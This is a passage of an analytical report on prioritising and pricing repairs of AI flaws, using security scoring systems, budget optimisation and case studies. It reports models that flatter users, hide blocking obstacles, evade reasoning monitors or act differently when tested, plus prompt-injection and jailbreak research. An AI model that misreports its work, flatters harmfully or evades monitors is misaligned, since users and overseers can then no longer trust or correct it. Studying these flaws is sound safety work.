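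In *Efficient Numerical Frameworks for Multi-Objective Cyber Security Planning*, Khouzani, Malacaria and colleagues calculate such fronts for security measures like access controls and malware defences. They minimise risk, direct cost and indirect cost, which includes annoyance at stricter password rules. They keep these three separate partly because preferences depend on the available options. Even a company that cares mostly about security may accept slightly more risk to save a lot of money.

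The case study has 27 measures, most with several levels of intensity, and 37 common vulnerabilities. There are about 10¹⁴ possible plans, but the integer programme finds an optimal one in seconds. Computing time is therefore no reason for a developer whose AI system has a few dozen flaws to settle for a ranked list.

A front may leave too many plans to choose from. In *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2025) deal with this by running their optimiser repeatedly and looking for measures that keep appearing in the best plans. In the six-flaw example, harmful flattery and file deletion each appear in 13 of the 18 sets on the front, the mailbox leak in nine and the biological jailbreak in three. A manager who doesn't know next month's budget could reasonably start with flattery or file deletion. But these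 counts only rank the flaws, and a ranking can't produce the best plan for every budget.

### Repairs that overlap or fail together

So far, the value of a set has been the sum of its parts. This is wrong if two repairs stop the same attacks. Suppose the company can protect the email assistant with two filters, each of which blocks 60% of prompt injections. Khouzani and colleagues offer three ways to combine them:

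- If the filters catch different attacks, their effects add up, to a limit of 100%.
- If they work independently, 40% of attacks pass the first filter and 40% of those pass the second, so together they block 84%.
- If any attack that fools one also fools the other, they block only 60%, and the second filter is a waste of money.

A list that scores the filters separately puts them next to each other near the top, even in the last case. In AI systems, one repair may also affect several flaws, for better or worse.

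Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, makes this a general objection to priority lists. When the benefits of different activities are uncertain and correlated, working down a list doesn't give the best set. According to Cox, scoring systems in fields from counterterrorism to software security don't account for these correlations and don't spread risk across different kinds of protection. Cox recommends choosing activities as an investor chooses a portfolio.

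Suppose a company can afford two of three repairs. Repairs A and B rely on the same untested training method, which has a 50% chance of working. If it works, each repair removes 60 points, and if it doesn't, neither removes any. Repair C uses ordinary software and has an independent 50% chance of removing 56 points. The expected values are 30, 30 and 28 points, so a company that ranked the repairs by expected value would choose A and B. But that pair has a 50% chance of removing no points, compared with 25% for A and C. Choosing A and C lowers the total expected value only from 60 points to 58.

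A company that cared only about the expected total should still choose A and B. Cox's objection therefore applies when benefits overlap, as with the filters, or when the company especially wants to avoid the worst outcome, as it usually does with catastrophic flaws. The objection also applies to the simple knapsack formula, which adds up separate values just as a list does. To meet the objection, the optimiser needs a value for each combination of repairs, which is much harder to estimate.

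Attackers who adapt cause another kind of dependence. Khouzani and colleagues compare a "passive" threat, in which attacks stay spread across vulnerabilities as before, with a "reactive" one, in which attackers move to whichever vulnerability now does the most damage. Plans designed for passive attackers can do very badly against reactive ones, even with a fairly large budget, but plans designed for reactive attackers don't do very badly against passive ones. The 133-point plan for 100 days leaves the mailbox leak open, and attackers could concentrate on it. Harmful flattery has no attacker, so nobody would redirect it to another product if the company repaired it.

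### Order and aim in recent tests

A budget method selects repairs but doesn't necessarily put them in order. *KEVGraph* (Omondi, 2026) studies both selection and order for 924 JavaScript projects that depend on third-party packages. One package upgrade can fix several vulnerabilities, so KEVGraph uses an integer programme to find the smallest number of upgrades that covers all 937 vulnerabilities with a known fix. It then prioritises upgrades that fix vulnerabilities on CISA's list of those known to have been exploited.

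With optimisation, KEVGraph needed 417 upgrades, only two fewer than the common rule of starting with the highest CVSS scores (419). A simple step-by-step method also found a plan with 417, while selecting upgrades in random order took about 495 on average. The order of the upgrades made a much larger difference. KEVGraph dealt with all five known exploited vulnerabilities in its first four upgrades, while the CVSS order reached the first at step 18 and the last at step 251.

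That advantage comes from looking at the list of exploited vulnerabilities, which a team could do without an integer programme. The count of 417 is also too optimistic, because KEVGraph treats a vulnerability as covered once the plan upgrades one affected version of a package, even though projects that use another affected version remain exposed. KEVGraph also assumes that every upgrade takes the same effort and never breaks anything. For a developer whose repairs take between two and 90 days, assuming equal effort would remove the problem that a budget method is meant to solve.

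*VulnGym* (Della Penna, Parracino and colleagues, 2026) tested patching rules against a simulated attacker. The network has 100 machines and real vulnerabilities from 2020, and the defender has too little time to patch everything. The attacker learns by trial and error how to reach the databases. One version, modelled on the hacking group APT41, tries to steal or destroy data, and another, modelled on APT28, tries to shut the databases down. The table shows how often each succeeded within a simulated year when the defender had the most resources.

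| What the defender patches first | APT41, layered network | APT41, tree network | APT28, layered network | APT28, tree network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vulnerabilities on important machines | 3% | 0% | 81% | 57% |
| Vulnerabilities with high CVSS scores | 83% | 72% | 94% | 90% |
| Vulnerabilities on well-connected machines | 92% | 81% | 99% | 95% |

The number of open vulnerabilities was a poor measure of safety. Against APT41 in the layered network, the defender who fixed important machines first had an average backlog of five vulnerabilities, compared with four under each of the other rules. The attacker also gained access to more machines than under the CVSS rule (19% against 15%), but rarely to the ones it needed. A budget method that maximises the number of repairs could therefore shorten the backlog but leave the most valuable targets open.

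The effect is partly as large as it is because of how the experiments were designed. Della Penna and colleagues rewarded the attacker for approaching sensitive machines, the same machines that the most successful rule protects. They also trained the attacker without a defender, so it never learned to work around one. Under all three rules, the defender patches vulnerabilities one at a time from a sorted queue. The experiments don't test selecting a whole set within the budget, as VULCON does.

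## Can the severity and exploitability of an AI flaw be measured?

The rankings and plans for the six flaws all took the scores as given, but some methods require more precise scores than others. Dominance requires only that the flaws can be put in order on each criterion. A decision tree requires each flaw to be on the right side of a few dividing lines, such as the one between partial and total control. A weighted sum trades steps on one scale against steps on another, so going from 2 to 3 on severity has to matter as much as going from 8 to 9. A budget method also adds up the values of different repairs, so three repairs worth 20 points each have to be as good as one worth 60.

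Software security is the best place to check whether real scores are that good, because CISA keeps a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, and no such list exists for AI flaws.

### Four scores for the same vulnerabilities

Koscinski and colleagues compared four scoring systems on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. CVSS rates severity, and SSVC recommends an action. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) and the Exploitability Index both concern exploitation. The Index uses a vulnerability's description and the affected product's history.

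The systems hardly agreed. The study sorted the scores into bands and calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems. Only five vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of all four systems.

Kappa overstates the disagreement for a team that only needs to rank vulnerabilities. Most CVSS scores fall in the upper bands and most EPSS scores in the lowest, so the two systems could rank every vulnerability identically and still have a kappa near zero. When the study compared rankings instead, using Kendall's tau, CVSS correlated weakly to moderately with both EPSS and the Exploitability Index. Some disagreement is also to be expected because the systems assess different things.

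Ties are a problem even for a team that uses only one scoring system. In one case, so many vulnerabilities had the same CVSS score that a request for the top 20 returned 198.

Attackers are known to have exploited 13 of the 600 vulnerabilities. CVSS gave 12 of these a score of at least 7, but it put more than half of the 600 in its top three bands, so a team would have had to patch most of the list to fix those 12. EPSS gave nine of the 13 a probability of exploitation below 10% and one above 70%. It had not yet scored the other three.

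Koscinski and colleagues then checked the EPSS history of all 1,226 vulnerabilities on CISA's list at the time. Only 19.9% had reached a probability of 50% before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no earlier score. The missing scores are a weakness, but the 50% threshold is a poor test of a forecast. If 1,000 vulnerabilities each have a 10% chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 100 of them, and a perfect forecast will have given all 100 a score of 10%. For setting priorities, it matters more whether the exploited vulnerabilities ranked above the others.

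### How EPSS learns from past attacks

EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. It works roughly as follows:

1. It collects facts about each vulnerability, such as its age, the software's maker, its CVSS inputs, mentions online and any published attack code.
2. It collects records of real attacks, for instance from network sensors and from decoy systems set up to attract attackers.
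3. A machine-learning model learns which facts tend to go with exploitation.
4. The model applies what it has learned to every published vulnerability and updates the probabilities daily.

The first version of EPSS was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), a paper by its makers. Later versions rely on far more data. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) mentions evidence of about 12,000 vulnerabilities exploited every month. Without such records, the makers could neither train the model nor test its predictions.

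The latest version of EPSS came out in June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 vulnerabilities. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the system's accuracy score rose from 0.514 to 0.633, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect model gets 1. *FORGE* (2026) criticises EPSS for treating published attack code as a warning sign without checking that the code works.

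Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested version 4 of EPSS as a ranking. They used EPSS and CVSS separately to select 5% of newly published vulnerabilities, based on the scores available 30 days after publication. They then counted how many vulnerabilities in each selection CISA added to its list within the next 180 days.

| | Published March–December 2025 | Published January–March 2026 |
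|---|---:|---:|
| Vulnerabilities that CISA later listed | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, in the EPSS selection | 16 | 3 |
| In the CVSS selection | 5 | 4 |
| In the CVSS selection with other tie-breaking rules | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| In neither selection | 21 | 6 |
| Expected in a random selection of 5% | 2 | 0.6 |

EPSS did much better in 2025. The 11 cases from early 2026 are too few to show which system is better. Both usually beat chance, but together they missed more than half of the vulnerabilities that CISA later listed.

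In 2025, 1,678 of the 1,919 places in the CVSS selection went to vulnerabilities with a score of exactly 9.8. A tie-breaking rule that favoured earlier publication, rather than any difference in severity, decided which vulnerabilities with that score were included. The selection also depended on which source's score was used. One vulnerability was selected a week after publication with a CVSS score of 9.9, but dropped out by day 30 because a score of 8.8 from NIST's database had taken precedence. Its EPSS probability had meanwhile risen from 3.5% to 63.8%, and CISA listed it in March 2026.

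### Orders last longer than numbers

Dominance would still be useful if scores changed but their order stayed the same. In *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this. They reconstructed the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015 and collected scores for vulnerabilities in its software. They had scores from both versions 2 and 3 of CVSS for 113 vulnerabilities.

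Scores from the two versions differed by 1.52 points on average and by as much as 5.7. The average exploitability score fell from 8.26 to 2.89, mostly because the older scale goes up to 10 and the newer one only to 3.9. Yet the rank correlation between the versions, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.86 for exploitability and 0.82 for impact. The change of formula would have affected a team that used only the order much less than one that added the scores to other numbers.

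Hellsten and colleagues extended the EPSS forecast from 30 days to a year by assuming that the monthly probability stays constant. The median probability rose from 3% to 35%, but the ranking of the vulnerabilities stayed the same. In a weighted sum of EPSS and CVSS, the longer forecast would give EPSS much more influence, although nothing about the vulnerabilities had changed.

The study also suggests that scoring systems with the same aim agree fairly well. The one-year EPSS forecast had a rank correlation of 0.77 with IronMiner, a threat score from the defence company Lockheed Martin that is also meant to predict exploitation. Both correlated only moderately with CVSS.

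Hellsten and colleagues had to turn SSVC's categories into numbers to include them in a weighted sum. They chose 2 for Track, 5 for Track*, 8 for Attend and 10 for Act, and call the conversion heuristic. SSVC ranks the four categories but doesn't define the distances between them, so the step from Track to Track* is one and a half times as large as the step from Attend to Act only because of the numbers they chose.

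### Old scores for attacks on language models

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) was an early test of these scoring systems on AI. The researchers collected 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and the poisoning of training data. They had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI score every attack with CVSS, SSVC, OWASP Risk Rating and DREAD, then averaged the three models' answers and reviewed the reasoning behind them.

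Many of the scoring systems' inputs barely varied across the 56 attacks. CVSS records how an attacker reaches the target, which was "Network" for 55 of them. SSVC records whether a working demonstration exists, and 53 attacks had one. DREAD's damage ratings were mostly 7, 8 or 9 out of 10. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that the existing systems are inadequate for such attacks.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The attacks came from research papers, which usually demonstrate the attacks they describe, so the uniform SSVC answers are weak evidence about flaws in deployed products. Averaging three models' ratings also tends to reduce the differences between attacks. Total scores could still vary when many inputs didn't. The eight poisoning attacks had CVSS scores ranging from 5.3 ("Medium") to 9.3 ("Critical"). Even if all the totals had been similar, the attacks might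 have been about equally serious, and nobody had an independent measure of harm to check the scores against.

*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a later review of threats to systems built on language models, found similar problems. It gave most forms of jailbreak the same ratings for impact and likelihood. The ratings also depended on the scoring system, with six threats rated "Critical" under OWASP's method and none under CVSS.

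*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* offers a partial answer to the 2024 test. It argues that attacks that look alike in isolation can differ once an assessor considers everything the attacker must do. For example, a prompt injection is harder if the attacker must first take over a user's session. When a step in an attack resembles a known software vulnerability, the method uses that vulnerability's score. When no record exists, it relies on a stated assumption, which other assessors can dispute, but they have no attack data to settle the dispute.

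*SkillVetBench* (2026) scored add-on "skills" for AI agents with CVSS 4.0. Average scores ranged from 1.84 for skills that expose data to 4.54 for skills that corrupt an agent's memory. A language model that reviewed the same skills still flagged the data-exposing ones as suspicious, because their instructions could lead an agent to send information elsewhere. Newer scales such as AIVSS add inputs designed for AI and may separate AI flaws better than CVSS does, but without a list like CISA's, outsiders can't check whether flaws with higher scores cause more harm.

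### What a flaw report contains

Better reports could eventually provide that evidence. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, an open-source form that sends a report of an AI flaw to several developers and databases at once. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The form collects information on two of the three criteria in the six-flaw example.

| Criterion | What FLARE-AI asks for |
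|---|---|
| Severity | Separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society |
| Exploitability | How common the flaw is, what resources an attacker needs and how to reproduce it |
| Fix cost | No field listed |

The core required fields of a flaw report cover the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Severity and prevalence are not among them, so some reports will arrive without either. When given, the answers are rough. A sample report about extracting part of an OpenAI model lists the severity as "high" and the prevalence as "uncommon". Such grades are enough to check whether one flaw dominates another, although they produce many ties. A weighted sum would need someone to decide how far apart "uncommon" and "common" are.

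The form has two severity ratings because researchers pointed out that a flaw such as flattery may do little harm to each person but a great deal to society. Using two ratings makes them more accurate, but it also adds a criterion to the Pareto ranking. If image mislabelling reinforced discrimination against disabled people and so did more harm to society than file deletion, file deletion would no longer dominate it.

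It makes sense not to ask reporters about fix cost. Estimating it requires knowing whether a flaw came from the training data, user feedback or the system prompt, and some of the experts doubted that outsiders could tell. The developer has to add the estimate after investigating.

### From one attempt to a hundred

A prevalence of "uncommon" can mean very different things for a system that gives varying answers to the same request. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

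1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Ranking attacks by success rate per attempt is sure to give the right order only if attackers get the same number of attempts at every flaw, and they don't. A company may close an account after ten suspicious requests for biological help, while a criminal can send 500 emails from different addresses. A jailbreak that works 10% of the time then has a 65% chance of working at least once, and a prompt injection that works 1% of the time has a 99% chance. Ranking by success rate per attempt would wrongly put the jailbreak first, so even dominance depends on an assumption about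 how many times attackers can try.

The formula also fails if attempts are not independent. Suppose an injection always works on one mailbox in a hundred, because of an unusual setting, and never on the others. Its average success rate is 1%, but sending it to the same mailbox 100 times is no more likely to work than sending it once. Testers can detect this by repeating the attack on each of several mailboxes.

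The chance of at least one success is a suitable measure for the biological jailbreak, where a single success could be catastrophic. For flaws such as harmful flattery, which can hurt a different person each time, the expected number of failures is more informative.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggested including success rates over several attempts in future scores, but noted that these rates are hard to measure. The difficulty is partly statistical. If an attack succeeds in three of 100 independent tests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 0.6% to 8.5%. Across that range, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts varies from 46% to near certainty. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a team needs about 300 tests with no successes.

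### Flaws without an attacker

In the six-flaw example, harmful flattery has an exploitability of 10 and the mailbox leak has 9. The score for flattery describes how often it appears in ordinary conversations, which the company can estimate from a sample. The score for the leak describes how easily an attacker could use it. The leak may cause no harm for months and then affect thousands of customers in a week, once somebody decides to use it.

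A team could compare both flaws on one scale by estimating how many harmful events each will cause next month. For flattery, the team would multiply the failure rate by the number of conversations. For the leak, it would also need to guess how many attackers will try. EPSS bases such forecasts on years of attack records, which an AI developer usually doesn't have.

FLARE-AI avoids a single scale. An early question covers whether somebody with bad intent could use the flaw, and questions about attackers follow only if the answer is yes. A team could likewise split exploitability into two criteria, frequency in ordinary use and ease of attack. Each would be easier to measure, but dominance would rank fewer pairs of flaws. In the example, dominance ranks six pairs without fix cost when exploitability is a single criterion. If the mailbox leak, the biological jailbreak and system prompt disclosure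 score zero for ordinary use, and the other three flaws score zero for ease of attack, it ranks only three of those six. The mailbox leak, for instance, no longer dominates file deletion, because file deletion happens without an attacker.

### When an estimate is wrong

On the three original criteria, file deletion dominates image mislabelling, and in no other pair does one flaw dominate the other. This result depends partly on an estimate that image mislabelling takes 25 engineer-days to fix. If it takes 19, it is quicker to fix than file deletion, which takes 20. Neither flaw then dominates the other, and all six flaws are on the Pareto front.

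An error of six days is thus enough to stop dominance from ranking any flaw on the list above another. The same error barely affects the other methods. With equal weights, the score for image mislabelling rises from 5.50 to 5.70, and the flaw stays in fifth place. The best plan for 100 days contains the same four repairs but finishes sooner.

Dominance is very sensitive to errors that reverse the order of two scores, because it depends on every comparison being right. If a team has a 90% chance of ordering two flaws correctly on each of three criteria, and the errors are independent, it orders them correctly on all three only 73% of the time.

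With other methods, a one-point error in a severity score can change the best plan. If the mailbox leak has a severity of 9 instead of 8, fixing it becomes worth 81 points. The best plan for 100 days is then to fix only the leak and harmful flattery, for 141 points, and drop the other repairs in the original plan. Such an error is easy to make, since even experts often disagree when they rate the same flaw.

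One reply is to use ranges instead of exact scores. A flaw then dominates another only if its least urgent plausible values are at least as urgent as the other's most urgent ones on every criterion, and more urgent on at least one. Any dominance found this way holds wherever the true values lie within the ranges, but ranges settle fewer pairs than exact scores do. The table shows how many of the 15 pairs remain settled.

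| Possible error in each direction | Severity and exploitability only | With fix cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 6 | 1 |
| Half a point, and 10% of engineer-days | 5 | 1 |
| One point, and 25% of engineer-days | 1 | 0 |

If scores can be off by one point, dominance on severity and exploitability still ranks the mailbox leak above image mislabelling, but it can't rank any other pair. Once fix cost is included, it can't rank any pair at all. An error of one point on a ten-point scale is hardly pessimistic for AI flaws, because success rates can still vary widely after 100 tests.

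Comparing ranges can also be too cautious, because it assumes that the errors in the estimates are independent. If the same engineer underestimates all repairs by a fifth, the order by fix cost is still correct, even where the ranges overlap. A team can rank some of the pairs that overlapping ranges leave unranked by asking directly which of the two repairs would take longer.

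## Does an AI flaw have a fix cost of its own?

Comparing how long two flaws would take to repair assumes that each has a separate repair. This is usually close to true for software, where a patch sometimes breaks a working program but an engineer can normally say which flaw it is meant to fix. It is harder to tie a repair to one flaw in a language model, because the same parameters produce its flattery, its obedience to hidden instructions and its useful answers.

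### Who pays for a fix

A developer has roughly five ways to deal with a flaw in an AI system, and only part of the cost is labour.

| Fix | What the developer gives up | What users give up |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | A little labour, and computing to process a longer system prompt | Some answers that were better before |
| Input or output filter | Labour to build it, and computing for every request | Harmless requests that the filter refuses, and sometimes speed |
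| Further training | Labour, data and computing, plus new tests of everything else the model does | Behaviour they had come to rely on, if it changes |
| Withdrawn feature | Revenue, and the work already invested | The feature, even if they never met the flaw |
| Delayed release | Time, revenue and perhaps customers | Improvements, including safer behaviour, until the release |

The engineer-days in the six-flaw example cover only the labour in the middle column. Suppose the company could reduce the mailbox leak in three engineer-days by making the assistant ask for approval before it sends anything. If customers send a million messages a day and take five seconds to approve each one, they spend about 1,400 hours on approvals every day, or some 170 eight-hour working days. That daily total is nearly three times the 60 engineer-days of the full repair. The company may reasonably give customers'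 time less weight than its engineers', since five seconds is a small nuisance to each customer, but a fix cost of three engineer-days leaves that time out.

The cost also depends on when the developer acts. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of a model with downloadable weights to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that nobody could take the weights back once they were released. OpenAI could still have published a safer version later, but anyone who had downloaded the first one could have kept using it.

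### What a safety classifier costs

The best public figures concern classifiers, programs that check requests or answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system trained to stop jailbreaks, mainly those that seek help with weapons. An early version withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests to be usable. The improved version let through 4.4% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 86% for the unprotected model. It needed 23.7% more computing and raised the share of refused requests in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

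A year later, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduced both the added computing and the refusals. A first check that uses little computing looks at all traffic, partly by reading signals inside the model, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. Anthropic puts the added computing at about 1% and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic at 0.05%. For a service that spends $1 million a year on computing and answers a million requests a day, the added cost would fall from $237,000 to about $10,000 a year, and refusals from about 3,800 to 500 a day.

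A company that postponed this repair in early 2025 because of its running costs should therefore have reconsidered a year later, even though the flaw had not changed. The percentages don't include the research that made the new system possible. They also apply to a narrow range of forbidden subjects, and a filter that covered more subjects would probably refuse more harmless requests.

Costs can also rise when a developer wants protection against more kinds of failure. With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI began to monitor broadly for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by the model that its users or developer did not intend. The Next Web (2026) reported that safety monitoring adds 20% to OpenAI's computing and expects it to become more demanding as models become more capable. The figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 1% because the two systems look for different things.

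The labour of building a classifier is hard to assign to any one flaw. Most of it goes into building the system, and training it to recognise one more jailbreak adds little. If the company in the example builds a classifier to stop its biological jailbreak, the 90 engineer-days also cover much of the work of protecting against the next one. The first jailbreak on the list then seems to take a lot of labour to fix and the second almost none, even if the two are equally dangerous and work in much the same way.

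### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how conflicting signals led to the mistake.

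The conflict began in training, where reward signals determine which answers a model learns to favour. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often identifies a real mistake, but users also tend to reward agreement. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

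Another conflict arose just before the launch. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had researchers working on flattery, but its release process included no test for it, so the managers had to weigh good numbers against a few people's impressions. They launched the update, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

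Neither a weighted sum nor a dominance check would have prevented the mistake, because neither can account for a criterion that nobody has measured. If OpenAI had also scored flattery, the new version would have been better on some criteria and worse on that one. A Pareto comparison would have shown the managers this conflict, but they would still have had to decide whether to accept more flattery in exchange for a more popular model.

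OpenAI repaired the model in two steps. Late on Sunday, 27 April, it changed the system prompt, which quickly eased much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

This repair took very little labour, but fixing flattery can take much more. Restoring the old version removed whatever improvements the update had brought, and it reduced flattery only to its earlier level. A company whose model has always flattered people has no better version to restore, so the example's 40 engineer-days are plausible even though OpenAI needed only a few. OpenAI also decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block future launches even when the measured results looked good, which shifts part of the fix cost from repairs to delays.

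The fix cost includes the loss to users who liked the old behaviour. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people objected, some because they missed the older model's warmth. In response, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

### One update, several flaws

The April update was a mistake, but successful updates also change several behaviours at once. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". It can do damage because a user who doesn't know a file was missing may rely on an analysis that left it out.

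OpenAI found that additional instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. This partial fix is easy to make, but it protects only people who use the model through Codex or add similar instructions themselves. Further training could change the model wherever it is used.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes from the system card that resistance to jailbreaks also declined during development, and that OpenAI compensated by adjusting when the models refuse high-risk requests. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, which makes the improvement in workplace behaviour harder to interpret, since a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than at work. Mowshowitz therefore takes similar scores on most alignment tests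 as a sign that developers are losing ground.

Comparing two versions of a model can't show which change in training caused which change in behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that provides better evidence. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security holes without telling the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. OpenAI researchers later found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore a model damaged in this way. Developers wouldn't deliberately train a commercial model like this, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary updates. But the results show that training on one narrow task can change apparently unrelated behaviour,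 for better or worse.

Developers don't usually train a model to remove one flaw at a time. OpenAI says the alignment improvements in GPT-6 Astra ranged from the composition of its first training data to the grading of its answers in the last stages. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. One could add up the cost of this work, but there is no principled way to divide the total among the failures it prevented.

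Flaws also share the cost of testing. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, recommend that organisations check that their fixes do not introduce new problems. They also describe retraining as a choice between the risk that the old model keeps getting worse and the risks that the new one fails in new ways or that the change interrupts the service. OpenAI retests its models against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. A developer has to repeat such tests after every update, whichever flaw prompted it, and each repaired flaw adds to the list of tests.

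### Flaws that developers can only reduce

A fix cost is also misleading if no amount of work removes the flaw. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection. SQL injection is an older attack in which a website's database runs text typed by a visitor as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it processes its user's instructions and the contents of an email as one stream of text. The Centre advises developers to limit the damage an injection can do, and not to use a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

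AI companies largely agree. OpenAI wrote in the same month that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded about 1% of the time in an internal test, and called even that rate a meaningful risk.

Developers can also overestimate how much a defence helps. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported that almost no attacks got past most of these defences. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

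Building the protection into the software around the model works better. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google and ETH Zurich, presents a system called CaMeL. One model plans the task using only the user's request, and another reads untrusted text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and checks it against fixed rules before the agent acts. This can prevent a mailbox leak that the rules cover, but the model can still be fooled, and a malicious email could still distort a summary. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Those seven percentage points of lost usefulness are part of the fix cost, and they can't be expressed in engineer-days.

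For a flaw that the developer can only reduce, a ranking should count only the risk that a repair removes. In the budget example, the best plan for 102 days included repairing the mailbox leak because the repair was worth all 72 of the leak's points. If the repair removes only part of the risk, it stays in the plan as long as it removes more than about 76%. Otherwise the 87-day plan, worth 133 points, is better.

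Whether a repair passes that mark depends on how many times attackers can try. Suppose a repair reduces an injection's success rate from 10% to 1% per email, attempts are independent, and one success does all the damage. For an attacker who sends ten emails, the chance of success falls from 65% to 10%, so the repair removes 85% of the risk and belongs in the plan. For an attacker who sends 100, the chance falls from nearly 100% to 63%, so the repair removes only 37% of the risk and does not belong in the plan.

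Partial repairs can also remove a lot of risk for little work. If the approval step removes 70% of the leak's risk, it is worth about 50 points for three engineer-days. The company could then add it to the other four repairs in the 100-day plan, for a total of 183 points in 90 days. The full repair would then add only 22 points for its 60 days, so the leak should move well down the list but stay on it. A team that marks the flaw as fixed will overlook the remaining 30% of the risk, which may grow if customers start approving messages without reading them.

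### One training run for two flaws

Repairing the mailbox leak and harmful flattery separately takes 100 engineer-days in total. If a single 70-day training run could teach the model both to ignore instructions in emails and to stop praising harmful plans, the company would have 30 of its 100 days left. That is enough to repair file deletion, which takes 20 days, and system prompt disclosure, which takes two. This plan would use 92 days and remove 72 + 60 + 35 + 18 = 185 points, compared with 133 for the best plan with separate repairs. Without the joint run, the company would need 122 days to remove as much.

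The plan would still be worth about 171 points if the training run removed only 80% of the leak's risk, so the result doesn't depend on a perfect repair. Side effects matter more. If the run also made the coding agent hide obstacles, as happened in some tests of GPT-6.2, and the staff valued the new flaw at 24 points, the total would fall to 161. An extra day of work on instructions that removed three quarters of the new problem would raise it to 179. The old plan would be better only if side effects reduced the total by more than 52 points.

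It is no longer clear which fix cost to list for the leak. Repairing it alone takes 60 days. If the company has already decided to repair flattery, adding the leak takes only 30 more days, because the 70-day joint run replaces the 40-day flattery repair. Likewise, flattery takes 40 days alone but only ten more if the company is already repairing the leak.

These differences can even change whether one flaw dominates another. When harmful flattery takes 40 days to fix, it doesn't dominate image mislabelling, which takes 25. A change in the company's plans for a third flaw can reduce the 40 days to ten, even though harmful flattery and image mislabelling are themselves unchanged. Harmful flattery then dominates, because it is quicker to fix as well as more severe and more exploitable.

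A team could divide the 70 days between the two flaws. The Shapley value, a standard method of sharing joint costs in game theory, averages the days each flaw adds over the two orders in which the company could repair them. That gives 45 days to the leak and 25 to flattery. The shares add up to 70 and are fair in a certain sense, but they mislead anyone who plans with them. A company with 50 days would conclude that it has time to repair the leak, although the repair takes 60 days alone and 70 as part of the joint run.

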